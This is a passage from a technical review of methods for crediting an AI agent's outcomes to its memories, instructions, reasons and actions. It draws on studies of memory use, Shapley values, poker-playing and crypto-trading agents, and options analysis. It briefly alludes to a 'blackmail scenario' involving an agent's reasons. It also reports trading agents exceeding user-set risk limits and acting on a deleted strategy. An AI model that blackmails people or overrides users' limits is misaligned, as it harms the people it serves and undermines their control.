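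Guo and colleagues varied which other memories the agent had, from none to as many as its memory allowance could hold. Always keeping all the others would amount to leave-one-out, which misses a memory's value when a duplicate remains. Unlike a Shapley value, their method doesn't average over all combinations. It always assigns credit to a memory in a particular situation.

Across 1,041 such comparisons, 86.9 per cent showed no measurable change. The average credit was 0.176 just after something had gone wrong and 0.029 otherwise. For example, a memory of a failed attempt can stop the agent from repeating it. The correlation between a memory's credit and its relevance to the current situation was −0.011, so choosing memories by similarity did not pick out the useful ones. Co-occurrence credit would have rewarded the many memories that had no measurable effect as much as the few that did.

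A working agent can't try every memory both ways before each action, so Guo and colleagues trained a small model to predict the credit. With 500 tokens of memory, the agent completed 86.57 per cent of 134 new tasks, compared with 82.84 per cent using the strongest competing method and 65.67 per cent using keyword search.

The method beats keyword search by a wide margin, but it beats the strongest competitor by only five tasks. The researchers also chose the better of two versions after comparing them on what appear to be the same tasks, which may slightly inflate the result. When GPT-5.4 chose the actions, keyword search did slightly better than the method. The predicted credit is useful for choosing among memories, but it correlated at only 0.22 with the measured credit, so it is too inaccurate to explain why a particular task succeeded. The method can also miss memories that help only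 in combination.

### Whether the agent used what it received

Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, search existing logs for evidence that agents used their memories. For each memory that reached the agent, a second model checks whether the memory was relevant and accurate and whether it contained anything new to the agent. The model then checks whether any of the agent's later actions used details specific to that memory, and whether those actions helped. General advice such as "run the tests" doesn't count as used merely because the agent ran the tests.

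They applied this to 8,000 attempts at software repairs, with four configurations of three memory systems. Between 71.5 and 98.6 per cent of the memories in a typical delivery were irrelevant, depending on the configuration. Of the relevant ones, the agent left 51 to 80 per cent unused. It acted on only 714 memories in all:

| Effect of acting on the memory | Number |
|---|---|
| Helped | 421 |
| Harmed | 16 |
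| Made no difference | 64 |
| Could not be determined | 213 |

The final outcome was a poor guide to these effects. The agent succeeded in 76.8 per cent of the 383 attempts in which a memory helped, hardly more than the 73 per cent it achieved with no memory system. Most of the help came on tasks that the agent could already solve reliably, so a helpful memory and an ignored one would get almost the same Memory Worth score.

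Conversely, 5 of the 16 attempts with a harmful memory succeeded. In one, a lesson about a different bug led the agent to the wrong part of a program, where it wasted several steps before a test showed the mistake. It then fixed the real fault. A success counter would have credited the misleading lesson with the repair.

A lesson's accuracy is also separate from its effect. Acting on ten of the memories helped even though they contained claims that the evidence contradicted, for example when a failed fix revealed the true cause. The evidence contradicted only 3 of the 16 harmful memories.

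These findings rest on the judgement of a language model that was also given the correct repair for each task. Xu and colleagues describe the results as observations of use rather than estimates of what would have happened without the memory. An agent may act on a memory and succeed even though it would have found the same solution a few steps later without it. The method is therefore better for ruling out credit than for measuring how much a lesson deserves. If the agent shows no sign of using a lesson, the lesson has a weak claim to credit for the outcome, although text can influence a model without leaving a visible sign.

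### When the recorded credit is wrong

Wrong scores would do little damage if agents ignored them. In *REPLAYLENS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered records of past actions and results to test whether agents ignore the scores. One alteration swapped scores between actions, so that an action with a score of 0.9 might now have 0.1. The other kept each action with its score but moved the pair to a different place in the list.

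GPT-6 Astra chose among four ways of selecting data for a classification problem. After allowing for random variation between runs, swapping the scores changed about 81 per cent of its choices, and moving intact records changed none. The model always chose the action with the highest average recorded score. Because it read the history correctly, it followed the swapped scores as closely as the original ones, even though they gave false credit.

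The researchers then let the model run experiments itself. It received the results of eight earlier experiments, ran three more, and submitted a final design. With the correct scores for the earlier experiments, its designs averaged 0.618 on a hidden test. With swapped scores, they averaged 0.359, even though the results of its own experiments were accurate. Random search, which tried three designs and submitted the best one observed, averaged 0.610 and 0.443 respectively. The model therefore did only 0.008 better than random search with a correct history, and 0.084 worse with a false one.

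The agent recovered better when repairing code, because it could apply a patch and see whether the fault remained. These checks corrected many of its mistakes. Swapping the recorded test results of earlier patches changed its first choice on 60 per cent of runs but its final choice on only 17 per cent. Its average score on hidden tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875.

These experiments attached scores to actions rather than to written lessons, and the researchers deliberately made the scores wrong. An agent might give less weight to a "helpful" count than to a measured result, but the same risk applies wherever an agent treats its records as evidence. Suppose a fault in the server agent's database swaps the success rates of rollbacks and restarts. The agent will start restarting servers when it should roll back, and it will do so more consistently the more closely it follows its records. If the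 restart score includes hundreds of old successes, new failures will lower it only gradually, and the agent will learn little about rollbacks while it avoids them.

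## Shapley values for the parts of an agent's instructions

The parts of an agent's instructions are easier to test separately than its memories or written reasons. The agent decides which memories to retrieve and which reasons to write, but a developer writes the instructions before the run starts and can leave out any part without the agent putting it back. If there are only a few parts, the developer can run the agent with every combination S and measure v(S) for each.

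### Five components in every combination

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did this with five common components of an agent, each a block of text in the prompt:

- Planning tells the agent to work out what information it still needs before it acts.
- Tool use gives it commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer.
- Memory tells it to keep track of the facts it has confirmed.
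- Structured reasoning gives it headings to fill in at each step, such as evidence and gaps.
- Reflection tells it to ask after each result whether the result was useful.

Liu ran all 32 combinations of the five components on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one. The agent scored 0.047 with no components and 0.210 with all five, a gain of 0.163 to divide among them. The table also includes a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which gained 0.271. Liu reports the Shapley values for the smaller model, and the other columns are calculated from the published scores.

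| Component | Alone (8B) | Leave-one-out (8B) | Shapley (8B) | Shapley (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.237 | 0.183 | 0.177 | 0.302 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| Reflection | 0.003 | 0 | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| Memory | 0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 | −0.010 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 | −0.023 |

In the smaller model, the memory instructions helped when they were the only component but hurt when the other four were present. Adding planning lowered the score in 15 of the 16 sets of components. The Shapley value for tool use exceeds the total gain, but the tool-use instructions also contain the command for submitting an answer. Liu acknowledges that agents without them may have scored badly because they had no proper way to answer.

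Tool use alone scored 0.284, higher than any of the 15 larger sets that include it. That score was probably high partly by chance, because tool use averaged 0.233 over ten repeated runs. This was still higher than the full set's 0.177 (p = 0.023). Liu repeated nine other larger sets in the same way, and all of them averaged less than tool use alone, though four of the differences were small enough to be chance.

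Liu also tested for *diminishing returns*, which would mean that a component never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Five components allow 325 such comparisons, and 183 of them (56 per cent) violated this condition. This is weak evidence against diminishing returns by itself. If every component added a fixed amount, random error alone would produce violations in about half of the comparisons, and the 95 per cent interval for the violation rate, 43 to 66 per cent, includes 50 per cent.

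In 18 of the 20 largest violations, a component's effect changed from harmful to helpful. Structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tool use, but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were also present. None of the 20 cases is individually statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The strongest interaction was among tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.212. If the two losses had simply added up, all three components together would have scored 0.145, but they scored 0.271. The interaction among all three is 0.175, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.352. In the ten repeated runs, the three together scored 0.220, compared with the 0.175 expected from adding the separate losses, so the gap was only about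 a third as large.

A regression that adds a fixed amount for each component explains 91.6 per cent of the variation in the 32 scores and predicts held-out scores better than a regression with pairwise interactions. Liu concludes from this that developers can assess components independently, but the scores don't support that for the four smaller components. Tool use alone explains 86 per cent of the variation. The separate effects of the other four explain about 5 per cent, less than the 8 per cent left for interactions and noise.

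### A larger model and a different task

With the 70B model, 14 of the 15 larger sets scored above tool use alone. Adding reflection to tool use, which had lowered the smaller model's score by 0.072, raised the 70B model's score by the same amount, from 0.369 to 0.441, the joint highest. The full set scored only 0.372.

This evidence is weaker because Liu ran the larger model only once, in a compressed form, and the gap between the best set and the full set was not significant (p = 0.13). In a single run, the best of 31 smaller sets is also likely to beat the full set by luck. With Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, Liu found almost no difference between sets of different sizes.

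On GSM8K, the school-level word problems, the smaller model did best with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. It solved 43 per cent with these three, 24 per cent with all five components and 22 per cent with tool use alone. In the published scores, adding reflection to tool use raises the result to 33 per cent, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43. This contradicts Liu's claim that a developer who added one component at a time would stop at tool use.

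The results also depend on the wording and order of the blocks. Liu rewrote the blocks in three equivalent versions, and tool use beat the full set in all of them. But the rankings of six combinations correlated only 0.14 to 0.49 between versions. Swapping the order of the planning and tool-use blocks changed the score by as much as 62 per cent. A value function depends only on which blocks are included, so it can't represent these effects.

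### Steps of a written skill

In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied Shapley values to *skills*, files of written instructions that guide an agent through a kind of task. They divided three skills into steps: nine for repairing a factory schedule, ten for filling in offer letters and eleven for turning a dialogue into a graph. They ran the agent with every combination of steps, which took 512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions of the three skills, respectively. Each version's value was the fraction of three test tasks that the agent completed.

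They compared exact Shapley values with leave-one-out and with each step's score on its own. The two simpler rules inevitably produced many ties. With three tasks, a version can score only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so each rule has only four possible results for nine to eleven steps. A Shapley value combines hundreds of comparisons and can separate the steps more finely, although all the comparisons come from the same three tasks.

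In the main test, the researchers removed the step that each method ranked highest, then the top two, and so on, each time averaging success over all the versions that lacked the removed steps. Success fell faster when they followed the Shapley ranking than when they used either of the other two rules or removed steps at random.

The comparison with random removal shows that the ranking contains information about these tasks. The comparison with leave-one-out is less fair, because the test averages over many incomplete versions of the skill, much as the Shapley value does. In the server example, the average chance of a fix is 0.35 over all sets without A, 0.40 without B and 0.425 without C, so C matters least by this test. But when the agent has all three reasons, removing C lowers the chance of a fix by 0.2 and removing B doesn't change it, and the leave-one-out scores correctly match these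 effects. The removal test therefore shows that Shapley values predict damage across all versions of a skill, whereas a developer usually wants to know about damage to the complete version.

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, compared Shapley values with leave-one-out on a simulated robot arm, both by removing inputs and by restoring them. The players were the robot's inputs at different stages of a task, such as its wrist camera near the start. They replaced selected inputs with uninformative ones and reran the whole task, so early mistakes affected what the robot saw later. When they removed the top-ranked inputs from the full set, Shapley values had no clear advantage (0.810 against 0.780). When they started with no real inputs and restored the top-ranked ones, Shapley values did better (0.104 against 0.017), but neither method restored much of the robot's success.

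They also measured interactions between early and late inputs, then used new runs to remeasure the pairs that stood out. In the new runs, pairs that had seemed to complement each other averaged +0.182, pairs that had seemed to overlap averaged −0.066, and comparison pairs averaged close to zero. This is better evidence of interactions than Liu's largest violations, which had no second test.

*SkillShapley* uses its values to give advice on writing skills. One step with a high value (0.116) told the scheduling agent when to try a different machine. A step with a low value (−0.019), in the offer-letter skill, only explained the cause of a problem in Word documents. Liu and colleagues conclude that useful steps connect a condition to an action. This is plausible, but three skills with three tasks each are a small basis for general advice.

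### How many runs it takes

Exact Shapley values for *n* reasons require a value for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. The usual shortcut is to average over a random sample of the orders in which the reasons can be added, instead of all of them. Each order takes *n* + 1 runs, one with no reasons and one after each addition.

When outcomes are random, both methods need extra runs. The table shows roughly how many it takes to estimate each Shapley value to within ±0.05, with 95 per cent confidence, if the agent succeeds about half the time:

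| | 5 reasons | 10 reasons | 20 reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations, one run each | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Every combination, with repeats | 2,624 | 18,432 | 5.2 million |
| Sampled orders | 4,620 | 8,470 | 16,170 |

With every combination, this means 82 repeats of each for five reasons, 18 for ten and 5 for twenty. The number of repeats falls because each Shapley value averages over more combinations. The figure of about 400,000 runs given earlier for ten reasons was for measuring every v(S) to within ±0.05, which is a harder task. For sampled orders, each change is the difference between two outcomes that are either 0 or 1, with a variance of about 0.5. The number of orders is therefore

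0.5 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 770,

or somewhat more if a reason's effect varies a lot from order to order. Sampling costs more than the full table for five reasons and much less for twenty. Kim and Park used 128 orders, and in a simulation with known Shapley values this gave an average error below 0.03.

Researchers also have to decide whether to reuse a combination's result each time it comes up in the calculation. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that if the model is run afresh each time, the credits may not sum to the measured gain. Storing one result per combination restores the sum, but it makes the model look less random than it is, and any lucky or unlucky result is reused throughout the calculation. *MeClear* (2026), which applies Shapley values to an agent's memories, treats the measured values as fixed when it analyses the error from sampling orders. Sampling more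 orders reduces that error but can't correct an inaccurately measured success rate.

Several recent methods try to estimate Shapley values from fewer combinations. The method in *SkillShapley* chooses each new version of a skill to test based on where its estimates are still uncertain. For a skill with *n* steps, it tests 3*n*² versions, which is 243 out of 512 for nine steps and 363 out of 2,048 for eleven. It came closer to the exact values than ordinary sampling did with the same number of versions. For 20 steps it would test 1,200 versions, but the results would be hard to check against exact values. Liu and colleagues describe their estimates as biased and intended mainly for ranking steps.

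*AgentSHAP* (2025) assigns credit to an agent's tools. It describes a setting that tests about half of all combinations of tools, or 130 instead of 256 for eight tools. At that rate, 20 tools would still need more than 500,000 tests.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) fit a model made of decision trees to a sample of combinations, calculate the Shapley values of that model exactly, and then estimate a correction for its errors. The method also estimates interactions within groups of players (here, the reasons), and 20 reasons form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The correction works well for single players, but for larger groups it can add more error than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 players, or when the number of sampled combinations is very large.

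### Objections to Shapley explanations

Most criticism of Shapley values as explanations concerns simpler models, where the players are inputs such as age or income, but some of it applies directly to agents.

A Shapley value is an average, so it can hide interactions, as in the server example. In the 70B model, adding reflection to tool use produced one of the two best agents, but adding it to the other four components lowered the score by 0.057. These effects nearly cancel in the average, so reflection has a Shapley value of −0.001, which makes it look as if it does nothing. In an extreme example from Kumar and colleagues, a model multiplies several independent inputs that each average zero, and every input gets the same credit even if one is far larger than the rest. Publishing the interactions as well solves this when there are few players, but 20 reasons have too many interactions to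 measure well or for a reader to take in.

Some combinations also make no sense, because *SkillShapley* deletes steps without rewriting the rest. A version may include a step for checking a graph but no step for building it. If each step in a skill depends on the one before, removing one can stop all the later ones. Liu and colleagues warn that a high Shapley value may then show only that the step is structurally necessary. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues more generally that some sets of inputs should not count. Developers can partly meet this objection by allowing only sets in which each step has its prerequisites, or by treating dependent steps as one player. Either choice changes the credits and needs justification.

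A stronger objection is that Shapley values can credit the wrong input. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. When both inputs are 1, changing the first changes the output, but changing the second does not.

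The standard method sets v(S) to the average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others vary. The average is 0.75 when neither input is fixed, 1 when only the first is, 1.25 when only the second is, and 1 when both are. The first input's Shapley value is ½ × 0.25 + ½ × (−0.25) = 0, and the second's is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25, so the second input gets all the credit even though it couldn't have changed the output.

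*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) concluded that such values should be expected to mislead decision makers. Létoffé and colleagues now attribute the problem to the value function and propose another, in which v(S) is 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the output and 0 if they don't, so the first input gets all the credit. This answers the objection for models with fixed outputs, but it is hard to apply to agents because no set of instructions guarantees success. The server agent fixes the fault only 70 per cent of the time even with all its reasons, so every set would score zero unless the engineer chose a lower threshold. Scaffolding and skill tests avoid the original problem more simply, because they measure success directly instead of averaging a prediction over imagined inputs.

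Splitting credit equally causes trouble when one player derives from another. *Asymmetric Shapley values*, by Frye, Rowat and Feige, is the main reply, and it had a large effect on A and B in the server example. In the paper's own test, a neural network predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When Frye and colleagues counted only orders in which age, sex, race and native country came first, sex had the largest value. It had been sharing credit with marital status, occupation and working hours, which it helps to predict. Putting effects before their causes instead shifts credit towards the most immediate causes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a different approach and calculates each input's total effect, including its effects through other inputs.

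These variants answer the objection only if someone knows which inputs cause which others. *shapr* (2025), a software package that offers both, requires the user to supply at least a partial causal order. For causal values, the user must also specify which groups of inputs are confounded, meaning that something outside the group influences several inputs in it. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a serious limitation. It matters less for instructions, because a developer writes the blocks and none of them causes another to appear.

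Finally, a high value doesn't mean that more of the same would help. Kumar and colleagues use a model that scores people by 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Someone with *x* = 1 gets the highest possible score, and the input's Shapley value is +2. Any change to *x* would lower that person's score, even though they might take the positive value as a reason to increase it. Similarly, a high value for a step about tables doesn't mean that the skill needs more advice about tables. No variant of the Shapley value fixes this, because the values describe the parts that already exist. To find out whether a change helps, the developer has to make it and run the agent again, which *SkillShapley* also recommends.

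### When the players are the agent's own reasons

Naudot and colleagues suggest that the same methods could treat the steps of a model's reasoning as players, but they leave this to future work. Xin and colleagues come close to this, but the experimenter controls the text they divide into players. Reasons an agent writes for itself are much harder to treat this way.

The first difficulty is that the agent may write a deleted reason again. Suppose an engineer removes A from the server agent's trace and lets it continue, but the agent can still read the logs and writes A again in 60 per cent of runs. Each value measured without A is then a weighted average, 40 per cent the true value without A and 60 per cent the value with it. When B and C are kept, the measured chance of a fix is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62 instead of 0.5.

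| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values if A stays away | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Shapley values if A returns in 60% of runs | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

A drops from first place to second and C takes the lead, although the agent responds to each reason exactly as before. A loses credit because the logs make A obvious, so it often appears in runs meant to exclude it. B loses credit because A is now often present when B should be the only reason, and A already produces the effect B would have had. C gains credit because A, which strengthens C's effect, is present more often. The total credit also shrinks because runs meant to have no reasons often contain A.

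The engineer can prevent this by keeping the rest of the trace fixed. But the agent may have written C only because it had noticed A, so it might never produce a trace with C but not A. As with the handwritten doubts in the blackmail scenario, its response to such a trace may then be weak evidence of how it normally decides. Resampling until A no longer appears gives more natural text but keeps only unusual runs, and it takes a lot of compute when the engineer needs runs without A, without B and without both.

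An agent's reasons may not even form a fixed set of players. A skill has the same ten steps on every run, but an agent may cite three reasons on one run and five on the next, in different words. Liu and colleagues note that their method suits a fixed set of players and that workflows of varying length make the game less well defined. An engineer could group similar reasons across many runs, but the reasons in each group would differ in detail and in what came before them.

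When a reason restates something in the agent's input, it is often better to use the input facts as the players in the Shapley calculation. For example, if the timing of the errors is removed from the logs, the agent can still write a natural trace, although the credit then belongs to the information and not to the written reason.

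## Poker hands and trades: good reasons and good luck

Even an accurate value function gives only a chance of success, and any single outcome also depends on luck. In card games and markets, luck matters so much that sound decisions often lose. Suppose a poker player must pay 10 chips to stay in a hand when the pot holds 50, and has a 42 per cent chance of winning. Ignoring later bets, paying loses 58 per cent of the time but gains an average of

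0.42 × 50 − 0.58 × 10 = 15.2 chips.

Anyone who judged the player's reasons by the result of this one hand would probably reject them.

### Scoring the decision instead of the chips

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em against each other in a simulator that compared every decision with a reference action based on equity and pot odds. *Equity* is the player's chance of winning, which the simulator estimated from 500 random deals. *Pot odds* are the cost of calling (matching the current bet) divided by the pot plus that cost, here 10 / 60 = 0.167. Calling breaks even when equity equals the pot odds. The reference action is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise.

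In the main test, the agents wrote down their equity, the pot odds, the rule and a decision before acting. This let Wang check separately whether the decision followed from the stated reasoning and whether the agent carried it out.

The agents nearly always carried out their stated decisions. The action contradicted the decision in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a program tried to extract Haiku's decisions from ordinary prose, the apparent rate of contradiction was 26 per cent, because the prose often mentioned actions that Haiku went on to reject and the program mistook these for the decision. The program in Rastogi's experiment made a similar error with rejected film titles.

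The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. Haiku matched the reference action only 62.1 per cent of the time. Wang sorted the errors that had complete written reasoning into three groups:

| Source of error | Haiku (653 errors) | DeepSeek (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision broke the agent's own stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
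| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. The rule it had just written required a raise, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". In 99.5 per cent of Haiku's 218 errors of this kind, the rule required a raise and the agent did something more cautious. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, such errors fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6 to 68.8 per cent.

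In that hand, the equity and pot odds are good reasons not to fold, but only the remark about marginal strength explains why Haiku called instead of raising. If the hand had won, an investigator who credited the win entirely to the calculation would have missed the consideration that apparently set the size of the bet.

Haiku's caution may not have been a mistake. When nobody has bet, staying in costs nothing, so the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05. Good players often don't raise with hands that weak. Because the rule requires so many raises, it also gives an agent more chances to err by being too cautious than by being too bold. Wang describes the rule as a simplified heuristic and notes that a decision can contradict an agent's stated rule whether or not the rule is good. That is true, but it doesn't show whether Haiku's caution lost it any chips.

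DeepSeek rarely broke its stated rule, but this consistency doesn't show that the numbers it wrote caused its actions.

### Keeping the luck and changing the actions

Scoring decisions against a reference avoids the effect of luck but doesn't divide credit for the outcome. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) propose a way to separate the effects of an agent's actions from those of chance. They designed it for reinforcement learning, so the Shapley calculation divides credit among actions rather than reasons.

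The method starts from one recorded episode. It replaces some of the actions with ones drawn from a *baseline policy*, a rule for what the agent might have done instead, and simulates the result. The simulator reuses a recorded chance event if it comes up again in the same situation after the same action, and otherwise draws a new one. If Z is the set of replaced actions, the value function is

f(Z) = Y − E[Y_Z],

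where Y is the observed outcome and E[Y_Z] is the average outcome after the replacements. The Shapley formula then divides f between the actions. The credits sum to the observed outcome minus the average outcome with every action replaced.

In a simplified version of the paper's example, the agent takes two actions. It first chooses between a game of skill and a coin toss. In the game of skill, its second action is either right, which earns 1, or wrong, which earns 0. In the coin toss, the coin lands at once, heads earns 1, and the second action has no effect. The agent and the baseline both choose at random.

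| Episode and outcome | Average if first action replaced | Average if second replaced | Average if both replaced | Credit to first | Credit to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, right action: 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Coin, heads: 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coin, tails: 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

In the first row, replacing the first action leads half the time back to the game of skill, where the recorded right action still wins. Otherwise it leads to a coin toss, which the agent wins half the time. The average is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

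The second action correctly gets no credit after a coin toss, although a learner that rewarded every action in a winning episode would have reinforced it. But choosing the coin toss gets 0.25 when the coin lands heads, twice as much as choosing the game of skill gets in the first row. This is because the method holds the lucky toss fixed, and given that toss, the choice turned out better than the average alternative. The credit for choosing the coin averages zero over many tosses, but in a single episode a choice can still get credit for good luck.

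The credit also depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues analysed a 13-step task in which an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. All the steps received fairly similar credit when the baseline was random behaviour. With a baseline that followed the shortest path but ignored walls, the steps after the door received almost none, because the baseline would have taken them anyway. In poker, the credit for a call would depend on whether it is compared with folding, raising or playing at random.

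The new method helped training most when outcomes were noisy or delayed. In a 100-step version of the skill-and-luck game, several older methods did as well or better when the rewards had no added noise, but the new method did best once the researchers added a lot of noise. In another task, the agent had to resist small immediate rewards to reach a larger one at the end. Only the new method, combined with a technique for replaying important episodes, still worked well when this task had more than 10 steps. It needed fewer episodes than the other methods on this task, but no less simulation overall.

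An engineer could adapt the idea to stated reasons by removing a reason, letting the agent decide again, and playing out the hand with the same cards. Some of the luck then cancels out, so the comparison needs fewer hands. For a trade too small to affect the market, the engineer could replay recorded prices instead of cards.

### What drove the trades in two fleets

A trading agent's explanation usually concerns what to buy or sell. The result also depends on how much the agent borrows, when it closes the trade and which options its software displays. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets of cryptocurrency agents that their own laboratory ran. One traded real money for 3,505 user-funded accounts over 21 days. The other, called DXAP, had more than 500 user-created agents and traded mostly simulated money at live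 prices from June to August 2026.

In DXAP, users set a risk slider from 1 to 5. Each step up raised an agent's leverage, the size of its position relative to the money behind it, by an average of 0.425. Differences between agents accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in leverage, while market conditions accounted for almost none. The median leverage was 5 in both calm and turbulent markets, although price swings were 5.7 times as large for the most turbulent sixth of trades as for the calmest sixth. Users chose their own settings, so part of the slider's apparent effect may come from other choices that differ between cautious and bold users.

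The evidence about the display is stronger. DXAP showed its agents the three assets that had risen most, but not the fourth. Agents were 1.75 times as likely to choose the third asset as the fourth, though the two were in similar market conditions. An agent might explain buying the third asset by its strong momentum, but the fourth would have strong momentum too. Momentum could still have influenced the choice, but only among the assets on display.

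The laboratory also tried making agents calculate how far the price could move before the exchange forcibly closed, or liquidated, their position. Agents stated this distance in 45 per cent of the turns in which they opened a trade, but they chose the same position sizes. The liquidation rate was 5.8 per cent when they stated the distance and 1.2 per cent when they didn't. Barton and colleagues think that agents tended to state the distance when they already intended an aggressive trade. If so, a regression of results on stated reasons would wrongly attribute losses to stating the distance.

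Written strategies did matter in some cases. When users named a specific leverage in their strategy, the correlation with actual leverage was 0.84. DXAP agents also often traded more than their slider allowed if the strategy demanded it. One agent opened 31 of 32 positions under a deleted strategy, which it was still citing three weeks later. Even so, the record shows that an agent's own account of a trade can leave out much of what determined its size and selection.

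The way agents closed positions makes it even harder to credit results to their reasons for opening them. At some point within 24 hours, 43.2 per cent of DXAP positions were up by at least 3 per cent, but nearly half of those eventually closed at a loss. Judging reasons by the final result would often have counted a correct reason for buying as wrong because the agent sold too late. Barton and colleagues estimate that automatically closing every position at a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, although the fleet would still have lost money.

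### Sorting trades by their written thesis

*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on trading options, which are contracts that give the holder a right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. Each agent wrote a thesis for its trades. The researchers' scheme classifies a trade as *directional* if the thesis rests mainly on a view that the price will rise or fall, and as *structural* if it rests mainly on how options work, for example on whether the market is overestimating future price swings. The scheme is meant to show whether profits come from a repeatable advantage or a lucky run of bets on direction.

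The distinction matters because a correct forecast can lose money. Before Meta's earnings report, one agent bought options that would pay off if the share price moved far enough in either direction. The price rose from $540 to $580 overnight, but the position lost 19 per cent. Options are expensive before an announcement because traders expect a large move, and their prices fall once the uncertainty has passed. The agent was right that the shares would move, but the move was too small to make up for that fall.

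The labels describe only what an agent wrote, and an agent can write about volatility while in effect betting on rising prices. An agent can also have a wrong structural thesis or show real skill with a directional one. Sorting trades by these labels can suggest which profits to investigate, but it can't separate skill from luck by itself.

Luo and colleagues also split each profit or loss mathematically, according to what changed in the market:

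change in value ≈ δΔS + ½γ(ΔS)² + θΔt + νΔσ + ε.

Here ΔS is the change in the share price, Δt the time that passed, and Δσ the change in *implied volatility*, the amount of future movement implied by option prices. The Greek letters in front of them measure how sensitive the option is to each change, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the average loss on an earnings report was $102:

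| Source | Average dollars per report |
|---|---|
| Direction of the share price (δ) | +659 |
| Size of the price move (γ) | +20,157 |
| Passing time (θ) | −1,503 |
| Implied volatility (ν) | +260 |
| Two small joint effects | −33 |
| Unexplained (ε) | −19,642 |

The unexplained part is almost 200 times the loss. The formula assumes small changes, but share prices jump after earnings reports. Many recorded option prices also stayed the same for minutes while the shares moved. Luo and colleagues therefore warn against treating this breakdown as an explanation of profit. The method worked much better for same-day-expiry options on a broad stock-market fund.

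Changing the agents' inputs revealed more about their reasoning. When the researchers removed the sensitivities and some of the price history, three models cut their trades in same-day options from an average of 29.5 per session to 4.4. One of them stopped trading altogether in 95.8 per cent of sessions. The information clearly influenced the agents' decisions, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect on returns.

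### Who gets the extra 0.2 points

Investment managers have long divided returns between decisions. The standard method, which Gary Brinson and co-authors developed in the 1980s, compares a portfolio with a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has 50 per cent of its money in technology shares, which return 4 per cent. The portfolio has 60 per cent in technology, and its chosen shares return 6 per cent. To keep the example simple, the rest of both is cash that earns nothing. The portfolio then returns 3.6 per cent and the benchmark 2.0 per cent, a difference of 1.6 percentage points:

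| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation: more money in technology | (60% − 50%) × 4% | 0.4 |
| Selection: better technology shares | 50% × (6% − 4%) | 1.0 |
| Interaction: more money in the better shares | (60% − 50%) × (6% − 4%) | 0.2 |
| Total | | 1.6 |

The interaction is a joint part like the one for reasons A and C in the server example. Leave-one-out counts all of it for each decision, so the credits are 0.6 and 1.2, which sum to 1.8. The Shapley value splits it equally between the decisions, so the credits are 0.5 and 1.1.

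Managers often add the 0.2 to selection. This makes sense if one person sets the weights and another then picks shares with the money allotted, because the second person earned an extra 2 per cent on all of it. If the first person increased the weight because the share picker was good, the 0.2 arguably belongs to allocation. The two answers correspond to different orders of arrival in the Shapley calculation.

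Losses are divided in the same way. If the chosen shares had returned only 2 per cent, selection would have reduced the return by 1.0 points and the interaction by another 0.2. A share picker who had claimed the interaction when it was a gain might now object that someone else had put too much money in technology. Whoever assigns the interaction should therefore choose the rule before seeing the result. When one agent makes both decisions, nobody needs to be paid separately, so it is simpler to report the 0.2 as a joint effect.

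This method divides a return between decisions, but an agent's reasons may not correspond one-to-one with its decisions. A single forecast of strong technology sales could lead the agent both to increase the weight and to pick particular shares, in which case all 1.6 points could arguably be credited to the forecast. The method also doesn't show whether the shares did well because of the agent's analysis or by chance.

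### How many trades make a track record

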